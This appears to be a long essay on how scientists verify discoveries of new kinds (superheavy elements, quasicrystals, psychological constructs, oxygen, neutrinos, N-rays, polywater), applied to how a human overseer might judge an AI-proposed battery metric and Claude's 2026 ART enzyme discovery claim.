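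In late 1998, physicists in Dubna recorded a decay chain that they tentatively assigned to element 114. Later data suggested that it came from a different isotope of element 114, or possibly from element 113. The physicists may well have made a new element, but they could not have shown which one. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the matter even now, and that the unions were right not to accept the chain as a discovery of either element.

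The revision also added guidance that claimants should state which criteria their experiment addresses, explain how they calculated the odds that a chain arose by chance, and say outright that they are claiming a discovery, because a "possible indication" does not count. It still deliberately omitted a checklist. Most of the people who wrote the revision came from laboratories that had discovered elements, which would have disqualified them from judging a claim but not from helping to write the rules.

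### Quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards, examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an electron microscope. When electrons pass through an orderly arrangement of atoms, they interfere and form a pattern of bright spots. Shechtman's pattern had rings of ten spots. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) reproduces his notebook entry, "10 Fold ???". When he tilted the sample, he found fivefold symmetry along several axes, like that of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces.

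Sharp spots meant that the material was a crystal, and crystallographers defined a crystal as a solid whose atoms form a pattern that repeats regularly in three dimensions. A repeating pattern cannot have fivefold symmetry. Suppose that it did, and that the closest two parallel fivefold axes were a distance d apart. Turn each axis about the other by 72°, so that both swing to the same side. By symmetry there must be fivefold axes at the two new positions as well, and the distance between them is

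d(1 − 2 cos 72°) ≈ 0.38d

which is less than the smallest distance in the pattern. With 90° in place of 72° the new distance is exactly d, and there is no contradiction, which is why crystals can have fourfold symmetry.

The proof is valid. The mistake was to assume that only repeating patterns give sharp spots. John Cahn, who worked on the discovery with Shechtman, gives a simple counterexample in *Quasicrystals* (2001). The function cos x + cos bx never repeats exactly if b is irrational, yet it contains just two sharp frequencies. Mathematicians already knew about such "quasiperiodic" functions, but Shechtman's team did not at first realise that a solid could be quasiperiodic too.

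Cahn first thought the sample was a twin, meaning several ordinary crystals that had grown together at an angle. Twin planes in cubic crystals meet at about 70.5°, so five wedges almost fill a circle and can imitate fivefold symmetry. But each wedge would still be periodic, so it would produce evenly spaced rows of spots. Shechtman's pattern had no such rows, and the distances between its spots followed the golden ratio, about 1.618.

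In *The Discovery of Quasi-Periodic Materials*, Shechtman (2018) describes two more tests for twins. He made four images, each from the electrons in one bright spot. If different twins had produced different spots, different parts of the sample should have lit up, but the same region lit up in all four. He also narrowed the beam to about 40 nanometres, and the pattern remained, so any twins had to be smaller than that.

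Publication was slow. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), some colleagues ridiculed the finding, and the head of the laboratory gave Shechtman a crystallography textbook. By September 1984 the *Journal of Applied Physics* had rejected a paper by Shechtman and Ilan Blech. *Physical Review Letters* received a shorter paper, with Cahn and Denis Gratias, on 9 October and published it on 12 November. On 24 December Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published an explanation and the name "quasicrystal". They drew on the mathematician Roger Penrose's tilings, which cover a surface in an orderly pattern that never repeats. In 1982 the crystallographer Alan Mackay had shone light through a model based on one of these tilings and obtained rings of ten spots.

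After the 1984 paper came out, crystallographers went back to old laboratory notes in which they had attributed similar patterns to twinning. They had recorded the evidence but classified it under a kind they already knew. Researchers soon reported materials with eightfold and twelvefold symmetry.

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, became the most prominent opponent. He proposed that quasicrystals were twins of cubic crystals with an enormous unit cell, the repeating block of atoms. His 1985 cell had 1,168 atoms, and he put the chance that he was wrong at 1 in 10,000. Cahn objects that Pauling had fitted powder data, which record each spot's distance from the centre but not its direction, and that Pauling's cell could not account for the published pattern from a single crystal. Pauling's *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal*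 (1987) proposed a different cell. In *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (1991), he needed a cell of about 12,100 atoms for another alloy.

A theory of this form is hard to refute, because a larger cell allows more spots, and a large enough cell will come close to matching almost any pattern. The quasicrystal theory would have been easier to refute. In work published in 1993, researchers measured about 1,200 separate peaks from one aluminium-copper-iron quasicrystal, and every peak fitted a scheme with a single adjustable length.

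Other evidence came from new samples and instruments. Shechtman credits the X-ray patterns from large single quasicrystals, first available in 1987, with convincing crystallographers. *Field-ion-microscopy contradiction of the quasicrystal model based on twinning* (Elswijk, Bronsveld and De Hosson, 1988) used another technique to argue against twinning. *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* points out that nobody has ever detected the kind of twin boundaries Pauling's model needs. The last objections faded around 1994, the year Pauling died.

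In the meantime, the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram". This wording, from the *Terms of Reference* for its commission on aperiodic crystals, appeared in the union's report for 1991. The report was printed in 1992, so accounts of the change give either year. The new definition describes how a crystal diffracts a beam and does not specify how its atoms are arranged. Crystallographers could therefore count quasicrystals as crystals without knowing which arrangements in general produce sharp spots.

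Some crystallographers disliked having to run a diffraction experiment before they could call anything a crystal. In *What is a crystal?*, Lifshitz (2007) still described this diffraction-based definition as provisional. Brock, in *Change to the definition of "crystal" in the IUCr Online Dictionary*, reports that in March 2021 all 39 voting members of the nomenclature commission endorsed a version that adds a second definition, based on long-range order among the atoms. The members generally agreed that this version was also an interim solution.

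### Psychological constructs

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety directly. They can check some tests against an outside criterion. For example, a pilot aptitude test is good if the people who do well on it go on to pass flight training. But nobody accepts any one behaviour as the criterion for being anxious. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They used "construct" to mean an attribute that people are assumed to have and that test scores are assumed to reflect.

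Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of the laws must involve observations. A theory of anxiety might imply that scores rise before surgery, fall after successful treatment and go with a faster pulse under threat. Researchers then test each implication. The sources of evidence Cronbach and Meehl listed include differences between groups, correlations between tests, the internal consistency of a test, changes over time, and the process by which people arrive at their answers. Studying that process can expose an artefact, for example if scores on a reasoning test depend mostly on how fast people read.

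The network also allows scientists to trust a measure of a construct over the evidence that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl used temperature as an example. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted the mercury column partly because it roughly agreed with touch. But the thermometer gave more regular results, such as steady melting points, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. By then, when touch and a thermometer disagreed, people assumed that touch was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same pattern in intelligence tests. Psychologists first accepted Alfred Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and later trusted the scale over the teachers.

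K could follow this path if it first predicted failures that the engineers already recognise and later turned out to be a better guide to a cell's condition than their own tests. But people came to trust thermometers over touch because of many regularities they could check, so an overseer should be careful not to accept K because of the system's own confidence in it.

A prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was poor. A determined defender of the theory can always blame the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl argued that the network and the steps of inference must be public, so that others can see what a defender has changed.

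A more serious problem is that predictions are easy to confirm where theory is weak. Meehl himself later described data on about 57,000 Minnesota school students in which all 105 pairings of 15 variables, such as family size and leisure interests, had statistically significant relations. A theory that predicts only that two variables will be related is therefore very likely to be right about that, even if the theory is false. The quasicrystal theory's prediction was much harder to get right by chance because it specified the positions of 1,200 peaks.

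In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske offered a partial remedy, proposing that researchers measure several traits by several methods, such as questionnaires and ratings by acquaintances. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should agree more closely than two measures of different traits by the same method. If they don't, the scores may mostly reflect the method. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom and two colleagues went further. They argued that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, and that correlations, however many, don't amount to this. This seems right as a definition of validity, but researchers still need evidence of the causal link, and much of it will come from the checks that Cronbach and Meehl described.

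### The tests that recur

Scientists in all three fields relied on much the same four tests.

| Test | New elements | Quasicrystals | Psychological constructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent access | X-rays, chemistry, decay into a known isotope | Electrons, X-rays, field-ion microscopy | Questionnaires, ratings by others, behaviour |
| Reproduction | Preferably another laboratory and another technique | Hundreds of alloys, made in many laboratories | New groups of people |
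| Prediction of new properties | A region of longer-lived nuclei, predicted in the 1960s | Positions of the diffraction peaks | Changes after treatment, differences between groups |
| Exclusion of artefacts | Impure targets, other reactions, chance decays | Twins, giant unit cells | Reading speed, effects of the method |

Independent access probably matters most. Without it, reproducing a result repeats the same errors, and a successful prediction may be only about the instrument. The engineers would have independent access to K if, for example, X-ray images showed a change in the electrodes of high-K cells that was absent in low-K cells.

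The cases differ most in what scientists still had to decide after the tests were done. Each possible element already had an atomic number, so the judges only had to decide whether somebody had found the element with that number, without reconsidering what an element was. Shechtman's alloy didn't fit the existing definition of "crystal", so crystallographers also had to decide whether to change the definition. They didn't adopt a new one until 1991, and they have been adjusting it since. For many constructs in psychology, it is still an open question whether there is anything to measure.

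Saying that quasicrystals had "no slot" is a slight exaggeration. Crystallographers already knew of some solids with small non-repeating distortions, and described them as slices through patterns that repeat in four or more dimensions. An icosahedral quasicrystal turned out to be a slice through a pattern that repeats in six. The mathematics therefore existed before 1982, but few people had thought to look for such a solid.

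This history counts against the premise that nobody can evaluate a concept without possessing it. Shechtman had good evidence that his alloy was neither a twin nor an ordinary crystal before he had a clear picture of where its atoms were. He got it using concepts he already possessed, such as twins and beam width. An overseer could do something similar for K without settling what battery science should call it. But Shechtman had years and a specimen he could study whenever he liked.

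### Essences and clusters

Philosophers disagree about what makes a grouping a kind, and their answers affect what evidence to look for. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that members of a kind share an underlying essence that explains their other properties. Gold, for example, is whatever has 79 protons in its nucleus. People used the word "gold" successfully for thousands of years without knowing this, but on this account they were already talking about that element, and fool's gold didn't count as gold even when they couldn't tell the two apart.

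Richard Boyd developed a different account in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly with biological species in mind. Robins share many features, but a robin can lack any one of them and still be a robin. In Boyd's view, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism, such as interbreeding or common descent, keeps them together. Matthew Slater later argued that the cluster only has to be stable, for whatever reason.

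Elements fit the first account almost perfectly, which is why the working group valued assignment properties so highly. Psychological constructs, when they are kinds at all, fit the second better. Depression might have no single underlying cause, and its symptoms could instead sustain one another. For example, people who sleep badly become tired, tired people concentrate badly and fall behind at work, and the worry keeps them awake.

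Quasicrystals are somewhere in between. They tend to be hard, brittle and poor at conducting heat, and their atomic order explains much of this. Being metallic also seemed to belong with these properties. Cahn wrote in 2001 that all known quasicrystals were metallic, but by 2011 researchers had reported quasicrystals made of colloids, which are small particles suspended in a liquid. Nobody could have learned from metal samples alone that the order was essential but the metal was not.

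If K is a kind of the first sort, chemists might eventually find one condition inside the cell that explains every high reading. If it is a cluster, there may be no such condition, and an overseer who refuses to trust K until someone finds one could wait indefinitely. The overseer would do better to ask how far its properties still occur together in cells from another factory, or with another electrolyte, and what causes them to do so.

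## Priority disputes and what they show about discovery

Chemists agree that oxygen is an element, but people still credit three different men with discovering it. Kuhn used the case in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to argue that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that something exists and what it is. The two steps can happen years apart, and different people can take them.

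### Oxygen

Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, made oxygen first, in about 1771. He called it "fire air" because things burned brightly in it, but his book on it did not come out until 1777. Joseph Priestley made it in August 1774 by heating a red oxide of mercury, and at first took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. The following March he found that a mouse lived in it about twice as long as in the same amount of ordinary air. He decided it was air with unusually little phlogiston in it, and never gave up that view.

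Antoine Lavoisier began work on the gas now called oxygen after Priestley told him about it over dinner in Paris in October 1774. Scheele had also written to him about it that September, though it is unclear whether Lavoisier read the letter. In 1775 Lavoisier still described the gas as a very pure form of air. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere.

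Scheele isolated oxygen first, but almost nobody knew of his work until others had published. Priestley published first, but he misunderstood what he had, and his samples were impure. Kuhn pointed out that if holding impure oxygen counts as discovering it, then so does bottling ordinary air. Lavoisier understood the gas best, but he wrongly believed until his death that oxygen was the "principle of acidity" and that the gas was a compound of this principle with caloric, a supposed fluid of heat. Chemists kept the first idea until about 1810 and the second for longer. If a discoverer of oxygen has to be right about what it is, Lavoisier had not discovered it by 1777, and no later date is an obvious replacement.

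Kuhn concluded that people are wrong to treat discovery as a single act, like seeing or touching. He made an exception for things a theory had already predicted, such as the elements that filled gaps in the periodic table. Scientists knew in advance what these were, so he expected each discovery to have a clear date and cause few disputes.

Priestley is an encouraging example for an overseer. He had the wrong concept, but his test with a mouse gave good evidence that the gas differed from ordinary air, and he needed no new vocabulary to observe the result. However, the test could not show whether the gas was a new substance or just better air.

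### Why scientists contest priority

The sociologist Robert Merton asked in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) why scientists so often fight over who discovered something first, as Galileo, Newton and many lesser figures did. He doubted that vanity alone explained it, because some of the people involved were otherwise modest, and friends and compatriots with nothing to gain often joined in. He argued that the disputes arise because science as an institution prizes originality. Scientists give their findings away when they publish them and keep little except recognition. When someone denies them that recognition, they feel wronged, and onlookers think a rule has been broken.

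The same pressure helps explain secrecy, hasty announcements and false accusations of plagiarism. But it also gives scientists a reason to check each other's work. A scientist who wants the credit has to publish evidence, and a rival gains if that evidence is bad.

### Berkeley, Dubna and Darmstadt

Elements beyond number 100 led to what Greenwood (1997), in *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111*, calls "a bitter cold-war dispute" between Berkeley and Dubna, although by Kuhn's account they should have been easy cases because each had a place in the periodic table. In 1974 the international unions appointed a panel of three Americans, three Soviet scientists and three people from other countries. The panel was supposed to get the two laboratories to repeat their experiments in front of each other's representatives, but its members never met as a group.

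The Transfermium Working Group, which had no members from the rival countries, did better. Greenwood, who was one of the nine members, puts its work at some thousands of hours over five years. He reports these conclusions about the contested elements and their neighbours:

| Element | Convincing evidence | Earlier or rival work |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Dubna, 1965 | A group in Stockholm claimed it in 1957; Berkeley's work in 1958 did not confirm this |
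| 103 | Berkeley, 1971, with credit to both laboratories | Berkeley's 1961 paper fell short; Dubna's papers from 1965 to 1971 came close |
| 104 | Dubna and Berkeley, about 1969–70 | Dubna's 1964 report was inconclusive |
| 105 | Dubna and Berkeley, 1970 | Dubna first reported attempts in 1968 |
| 106 | Berkeley and Livermore, 1974 | Dubna's work at the same time was not convincing enough |
| 107 | Darmstadt, 1981 | Darmstadt used "cold fusion", a method from Dubna |
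| 108 | Darmstadt, 1984 | Dubna also made it, with less detailed evidence |
| 109 | Darmstadt, 1982 | None; the first experiment detected a single atom |

The dispute over element 104 shows how much a rival team can add. The Dubna team expected the element to behave like titanium, zirconium and hafnium, whose chlorides evaporate more easily than those of the elements just before 104. They bombarded plutonium with neon, turned the products into chlorides within a fraction of a second, and sent them as gas through a four-metre quartz tube. Some atoms reached the far end and split there. When the team replaced part of the tube with a potassium chloride capillary, the splitting stopped, presumably because the new atoms had formed a compound that could not evaporate. The Berkeley team instead bombarded californium and curium, and traced alpha decays from the new nuclei to known isotopes of element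 102. Neither a mistake about how chlorides behave nor a misread decay chain would have affected both results.

The laboratories disputed when the evidence became good enough, which suggests that Kuhn was too optimistic about predicted discoveries. Establishing that something exists can also take years and several laboratories.

### The discovery profile

In its report on criteria, edited by Wapstra, the working group used three papers to illustrate the difficulty of assigning credit. Paper I gives evidence of a new element that falls short of proof. Paper II, perhaps from another laboratory, also falls short, but together the two papers make it certain that the scientists behind Paper I had observed the element, though they could not have proved it at the time. Do they get the credit, or do they share it with the team behind Paper II? If another team published a complete proof in between,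 as Paper III, does that team get all the credit?

The group proposed writing a "discovery profile" for each disputed element rather than giving a general answer. Each profile would be a history of the steps by which scientists became certain, with some indication of how much each step mattered. The profile for lawrencium, element 103, covered a decade.

The working group argued against always crediting a discovery to one team, writing that "an absolute priority would often equate to an absolute injustice". Evidence often accumulates gradually, and competent people who accept the same data can honestly disagree about how much they can infer from it, and so about when the proof was complete. An early paper may also have been right without being convincing. The group thought it would be wrong to give such a paper absolute priority, but also wrong to ignore it if others followed its lead. It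 also thought it absurd to give all the credit to whichever team submitted first when two had independently found an element within a short time.

Greenwood adds a case in which Group A publishes evidence that nobody finds compelling, Group B publishes evidence that everybody does, and people later realise that A's evidence had been compelling all along. A profile can record this, but an overseer would also want to know which group people should have believed in the meantime, and a profile cannot show that.

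The quarrel continued after the profiles. Greenwood says that scientists widely but not universally accepted the group's findings, and the dispute moved on to the elements' names, which were outside the group's remit. In the mid-1990s "hahnium" meant element 105 to some chemists and element 108 in IUPAC's proposals, and "rutherfordium" could mean 104 or 106, so Greenwood referred to the elements by number.

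### The enzyme system that Claude found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They started with some 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidates and then to 20, and wrote a report on each.

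Anthropic named one of these ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had already identified, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The row resembles the CRISPR array, which stores the guide sequences that direct an enzyme to its target. Researchers in Anthropic's laboratory showed that an infecting virus's ART array is copied into distinct short RNA molecules, so the repeats probably have a function. Nobody knows what it is, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes. Anthropic still described the function as unknown when it updated the announcement on 28 October.

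Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had made the discovery first. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish summary of a New York Times report, says the team had worked on these systems for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. Mestre worried that the team's data might have helped train later versions. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to records of that input. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

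According to Recul, Mestre told CNN in October that the two results were "essentially the same finding". His private Claude account held unpublished material on these systems, including draft parts of his dissertation. He did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, made a related point, noting that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The Copenhagen work was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not compare the two results.

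Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". One widely shared post argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. This is Kuhn's distinction again, but with credit given only for the second step. That standard seems too strict, because it would give Scheele and Priestley no credit, but it is right that ART is at an early stage. Biologists know that the array exists and produces RNA, but little else.

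### When a second discovery counts as evidence

If Claude and the Copenhagen team found ART independently, Anthropic may lose its claim to be first, but the case for treating ART as a kind gets stronger. The second finding would add very little to that case if Claude had learned of ART from the Copenhagen team.

Some invented numbers show how sensitive this is. Suppose that a research group would report a certain pattern half the time if it were a real kind, and one time in twenty if it were an artefact. One report multiplies the odds that it is a kind by 10, and two independent reports multiply them by 100. Now let c be the chance that the second group had picked up the first group's result and would have repeated it either way. The second report then multiplies the odds by

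(c + 0.5(1 − c)) / (c + 0.05(1 − c))

This is 10 if c is zero, about 3.8 if c is 0.1, and 1.4 if c is 0.5, so even a modest suspicion of copying removes much of the value of a second discovery.

Even honest groups may not be independent of each other. Two teams that search the same database will both find a repeat that came from an error in assembling the sequence. Anthropic's RNA experiment is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the database in that way.

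A historian can look at letters and dates for Scheele and Lavoisier. The equivalent for an AI system is a record of what it had seen, including its training data, its instructions and anything it looked up, and this record becomes part of the evidence for the concept. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues supply some of this evidence in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper on the finding. They report that session transcripts show Claude identifying the family by reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and they connect this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

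This is decent evidence that Claude did not look the answer up during the search. It is weaker evidence about training, since a model that had already learned that these repeats were interesting might also have stopped to look at them. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's denial on that point. The denial may well be true, and if so, Mestre's account of his own work could also be true.

### Whether credit matters to truth

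An obvious objection is that priority disputes have no bearing on whether a concept is any good. Element 105 has 105 protons no matter who made it first, and the working group itself said that, scientifically, it does not matter who makes a discovery.

The objection is correct about much of what people contest in priority disputes. Dubna submitted its convincing papers on element 105 between February and June 1970, and Berkeley submitted its own in April. Swapping those dates would change nothing about the element. An overseer can ignore questions about who was first and which name to use.

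But who knew what, and when, does affect how much the evidence is worth, as the numbers above show, and how far to trust the discoverer next time. Any biologist can look at the sequence and see that ART's repeats exist, wherever Claude got the idea. But the agents also wrote reports on 19 other systems. ART is some reason to take those reports seriously if Claude picked it out unaided, but a poor guide to them if Claude was repeating what a Copenhagen biologist had told it or if experts had steered it there. An overseer who cannot follow a system's reasoning has to rely heavily on its track record, and that record depends on which discoveries the system deserves credit for.

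Credit also affects whether anyone checks a claim. Berkeley tested the Stockholm claim to element 102 within about a year, probably partly because of professional rivalry. Rivals look for faults, but they gain from rejecting true claims as well as false ones, so the unions needed a neutral group to weigh what they said. K, the battery company's unexplained number, has no such critics. If the company keeps K secret, other chemists cannot test it and have no credit to win by trying.

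## Delays and errors in verification

Even when rivals want to test a new concept, the verdict can be slow or wrong. Scientists have taken decades to confirm some real kinds and have spent years studying others that did not exist.

### Why real kinds have had to wait

In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a particle that no instrument could detect. In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron, which usually carries off less energy than the nucleus loses. Pauli suggested that a light, uncharged particle, later called the neutrino, carries off the rest. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated that such a particle could cross about a thousand light years of solid matter before reacting with anything. Detecting any required an enormous number of neutrinos, which nuclear reactors eventually supplied. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines put tanks of water next to a reactor in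 South Carolina. A neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino) that hit a proton in the water produced a positron and a neutron, which gave two flashes a few microseconds apart. Cowan and Reines counted a few of these pairs an hour, and fewer when the reactor was off. By then physicists had relied on the neutrino for 22 years, because Enrico Fermi's successful theory of beta decay included it.

Recognition of element 113 was delayed because the test was slow and expensive. In 2003 a team at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, began firing zinc nuclei at bismuth, hoping that two nuclei would fuse. It detected one atom of the new element in July 2004, another in April 2005 and a third in August 2012, after about 550 days of beam time. The first two decay chains ended early because a nucleus of element 105 split in two, and the international unions' experts did not think these chains were enough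 to establish the discovery. In the third chain that nucleus emitted an alpha particle instead, and the chain continued through more known isotopes. The unions recognised the discovery in December 2015.

Recognition of elements 111 and 112 had been delayed in the same way. A team in Darmstadt claimed them in 1995 and 1996. Karol, Nakahara and colleagues (2001), in *On the Discovery of the Elements 110–112*, praised the quality of the data but found too few observations that agreed with each other or with known isotopes, and asked for confirmation. The unions accepted element 111 in 2003 and element 112 in 2009.

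Doctors resisted the idea that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* can cause ulcers because they believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and that ulcers came from excess acid, often blamed on stress. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall reported in 1984 that almost all their ulcer patients carried them. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria that year and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994.

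Part of the fifteen-year delay was due to the time that clinical trials take, rather than to prejudice. The early results did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, because bacteria might settle in tissue that is already damaged. Better evidence came in 1988 from a trial by Marshall and others with 100 patients. Healed ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those whose treatment had cleared the bacteria.

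### Papers recognised late

Case histories cannot show how common late recognition is. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, tried to measure it with citations. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly cite a great deal. Earlier studies had chosen cut-offs for how long the sleep had to last and how many citations had to follow. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, B. Let c(t) be the number of citations that a paper receives t years after publication. Draw a straight line ℓ(t) from its citations in the first year to its citations in its best year. Then

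B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

where the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. A paper that nobody cites for ten years, and that then receives 20 citations in year ten, scores 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90.

The team computed B for 22,379,244 papers from more than a century of science and social science. The top score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Citations of a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide began to rise sharply in 2007, after physicists had become interested in graphene. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The scores were continuous, with no natural cutoff between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition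 is not exceptional.

But citations measure use, and a paper's claims can be accepted long before it is much cited. Freundlich's equation was in chemistry textbooks during the 96 years before citations to his paper rose. The 14th paper on the list, in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics was incomplete, was famous long before its citations took off in 1994. Many of these papers were cited late because researchers had no use for them earlier, rather than because they doubted the claims. *Helicobacter* was different, because doctors had a use for the idea as soon as they believed it. *Delayed Recognition*, a study of which papers researchers cite together, lists eight suggested causes of delay. Only one is conflict with existing theory, and the others include information overload and authors who communicate badly.

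Late success is also rare among neglected papers. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used a search of about 7.2 million publications to estimate that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years will become sleeping beauties. Using a different definition, Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield found that 1.3 papers in 10,000 were neglected at first and highly cited later, according to *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*.

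Histories of vindicated ideas make resistance look like a better sign of truth than it is, because they leave out the many ideas that deserved rejection. People who defend an unpopular idea often cite Marshall and Warren, but they seldom mention failed claims like Amnon Marinov's. In 1971, his team claimed to have found element 112 in tungsten that had been bombarded by protons. The team and its later collaborators were still publishing in support of such claims in 1998. Karol and colleagues reported that independent attempts to repeat the process had failed and that the case had, if anything, become weaker.

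### N-rays, polywater and element 118

In spring 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected them by a slight brightening of a spark or a phosphorescent screen. *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society, reports that hundreds of papers followed. Many physicists saw nothing, and believers told them their eyes were not sensitive enough.

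One of the physicists who had seen nothing, Robert Wood, visited the laboratory in the summer of 1904. His letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, describes several tests. In one, Wood asked his hosts to say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They were never right, and they reported changes in brightness while his hand was still. In another, he secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenter kept finding the same pattern. He also replaced a steel file that was said to emit the rays with a piece of wood, and this did not change what the observer saw.

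*Nature* published Wood's letter on 29 September 1904, about a year and a half after the first announcement of N-rays. Within months almost nobody believed in them, though Blondlot never gave them up. Wood never saw an N-ray and had no theory of what one would be, but he could test the claims because he knew where his hand was and whether the prism was in place.

Belief in polywater lasted longer. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Nikolai Fedyakin reported that vapour condensing in very thin glass or quartz tubes formed a liquid that was about twenty times as viscous as water and boiled near 200 °C. The chemist Boris Deryagin took up the work, and others proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer. London South Bank University counts more than 500 papers on polywater between 1962 and 1974.

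Chemists had only micrograms of the liquid, so for years they could not analyse it properly. When Denis Rousseau and Robert Davis did, they found organic compounds like those in human sweat. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* gives Davis's explanation that vapours from skin and breath get into laboratory glass. London South Bank University considers this unlikely for the original experiments, and notes that some samples contained only silica, which had dissolved from vessels that chemists thought were insoluble. By 1973, after eleven years, Deryagin had agreed that impurities caused the effect. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reports that his group had detected silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples.

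In June 1999 a team at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced the discovery of element 118. After firing krypton at lead for ten days, the team reported three decay chains with 17 of the 18 expected alpha particles. Most physicists had expected this reaction to produce far too few atoms to detect, but the theorist Robert Smolańczuk had predicted a rate perhaps 100,000 times higher. Ken Moody of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory said in the Science News article *Researchers take an element off the table* that there "wasn't any reason to disbelieve it", because the result seemed to agree with the theory.

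Laboratories in Germany, Japan and France could not repeat the 1999 experiment in which Berkeley Lab claimed to have produced element 118. In April 2001 the Berkeley team ran it again, and Victor Ninov, who analysed the data, said he had found another decay chain. His colleagues searched the same file with their own programs and could not find it. They then checked the 1999 files and found that the three original chains were missing too. Berkeley Lab's *Results of Element 118 Experiment Retracted* (2001) announced the withdrawal that July, two years after the claim. Gregorich, Loveland and colleagues explained in *Non-Observation of the Production of Superheavy Nuclei* that the chains "are not in the original data files".

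Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002) reports that the laboratory's investigating committee concluded Ninov had fabricated the decay chains, which he denies. The committee also criticised the rest of the team. Fifteen people had signed the 1999 paper, but only Ninov had worked directly from the raw data. A Russian and American team did make element 118 in Dubna, by another reaction, and the international chemistry and physics unions recognised it in 2015.

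The affair also made the experts' caution over element 112 look wise. In December 2001 the Darmstadt group reported that two chains in its papers on elements 110 to 112 were not in its data. One of these was from element 112, for which the group had reported only two chains. The experts did not know this when they asked for confirmation. Their caution delayed recognition of a real element by several years, but it also kept them from accepting the element when only one of its two reported chains was in the data.

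### Waiting for a result and waiting for a standard

Cao and Yang distinguish checks that are merely slow from checks that lack a standard. This distinction is part of what they call the "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. The neutrino and element 113 had known standards. In 1930 a physicist could already have said that detecting a neutrino when it hit something would settle whether neutrinos exist. In such cases more time and money bring an answer closer, and people can at least estimate how much of each they will need.

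Gregor Mendel's work on peas shows the difference between checking a result and judging the concept behind it. In 1866 he reported that traits in the second generation of his crosses appeared in a ratio of about three to one. Any botanist with a garden and a few summers could have checked that. But counting more peas could not have settled whether his inherited "factors" deserved a central place in biology, because their value came largely from theories about chromosomes and about how populations evolve, which had not yet been developed.

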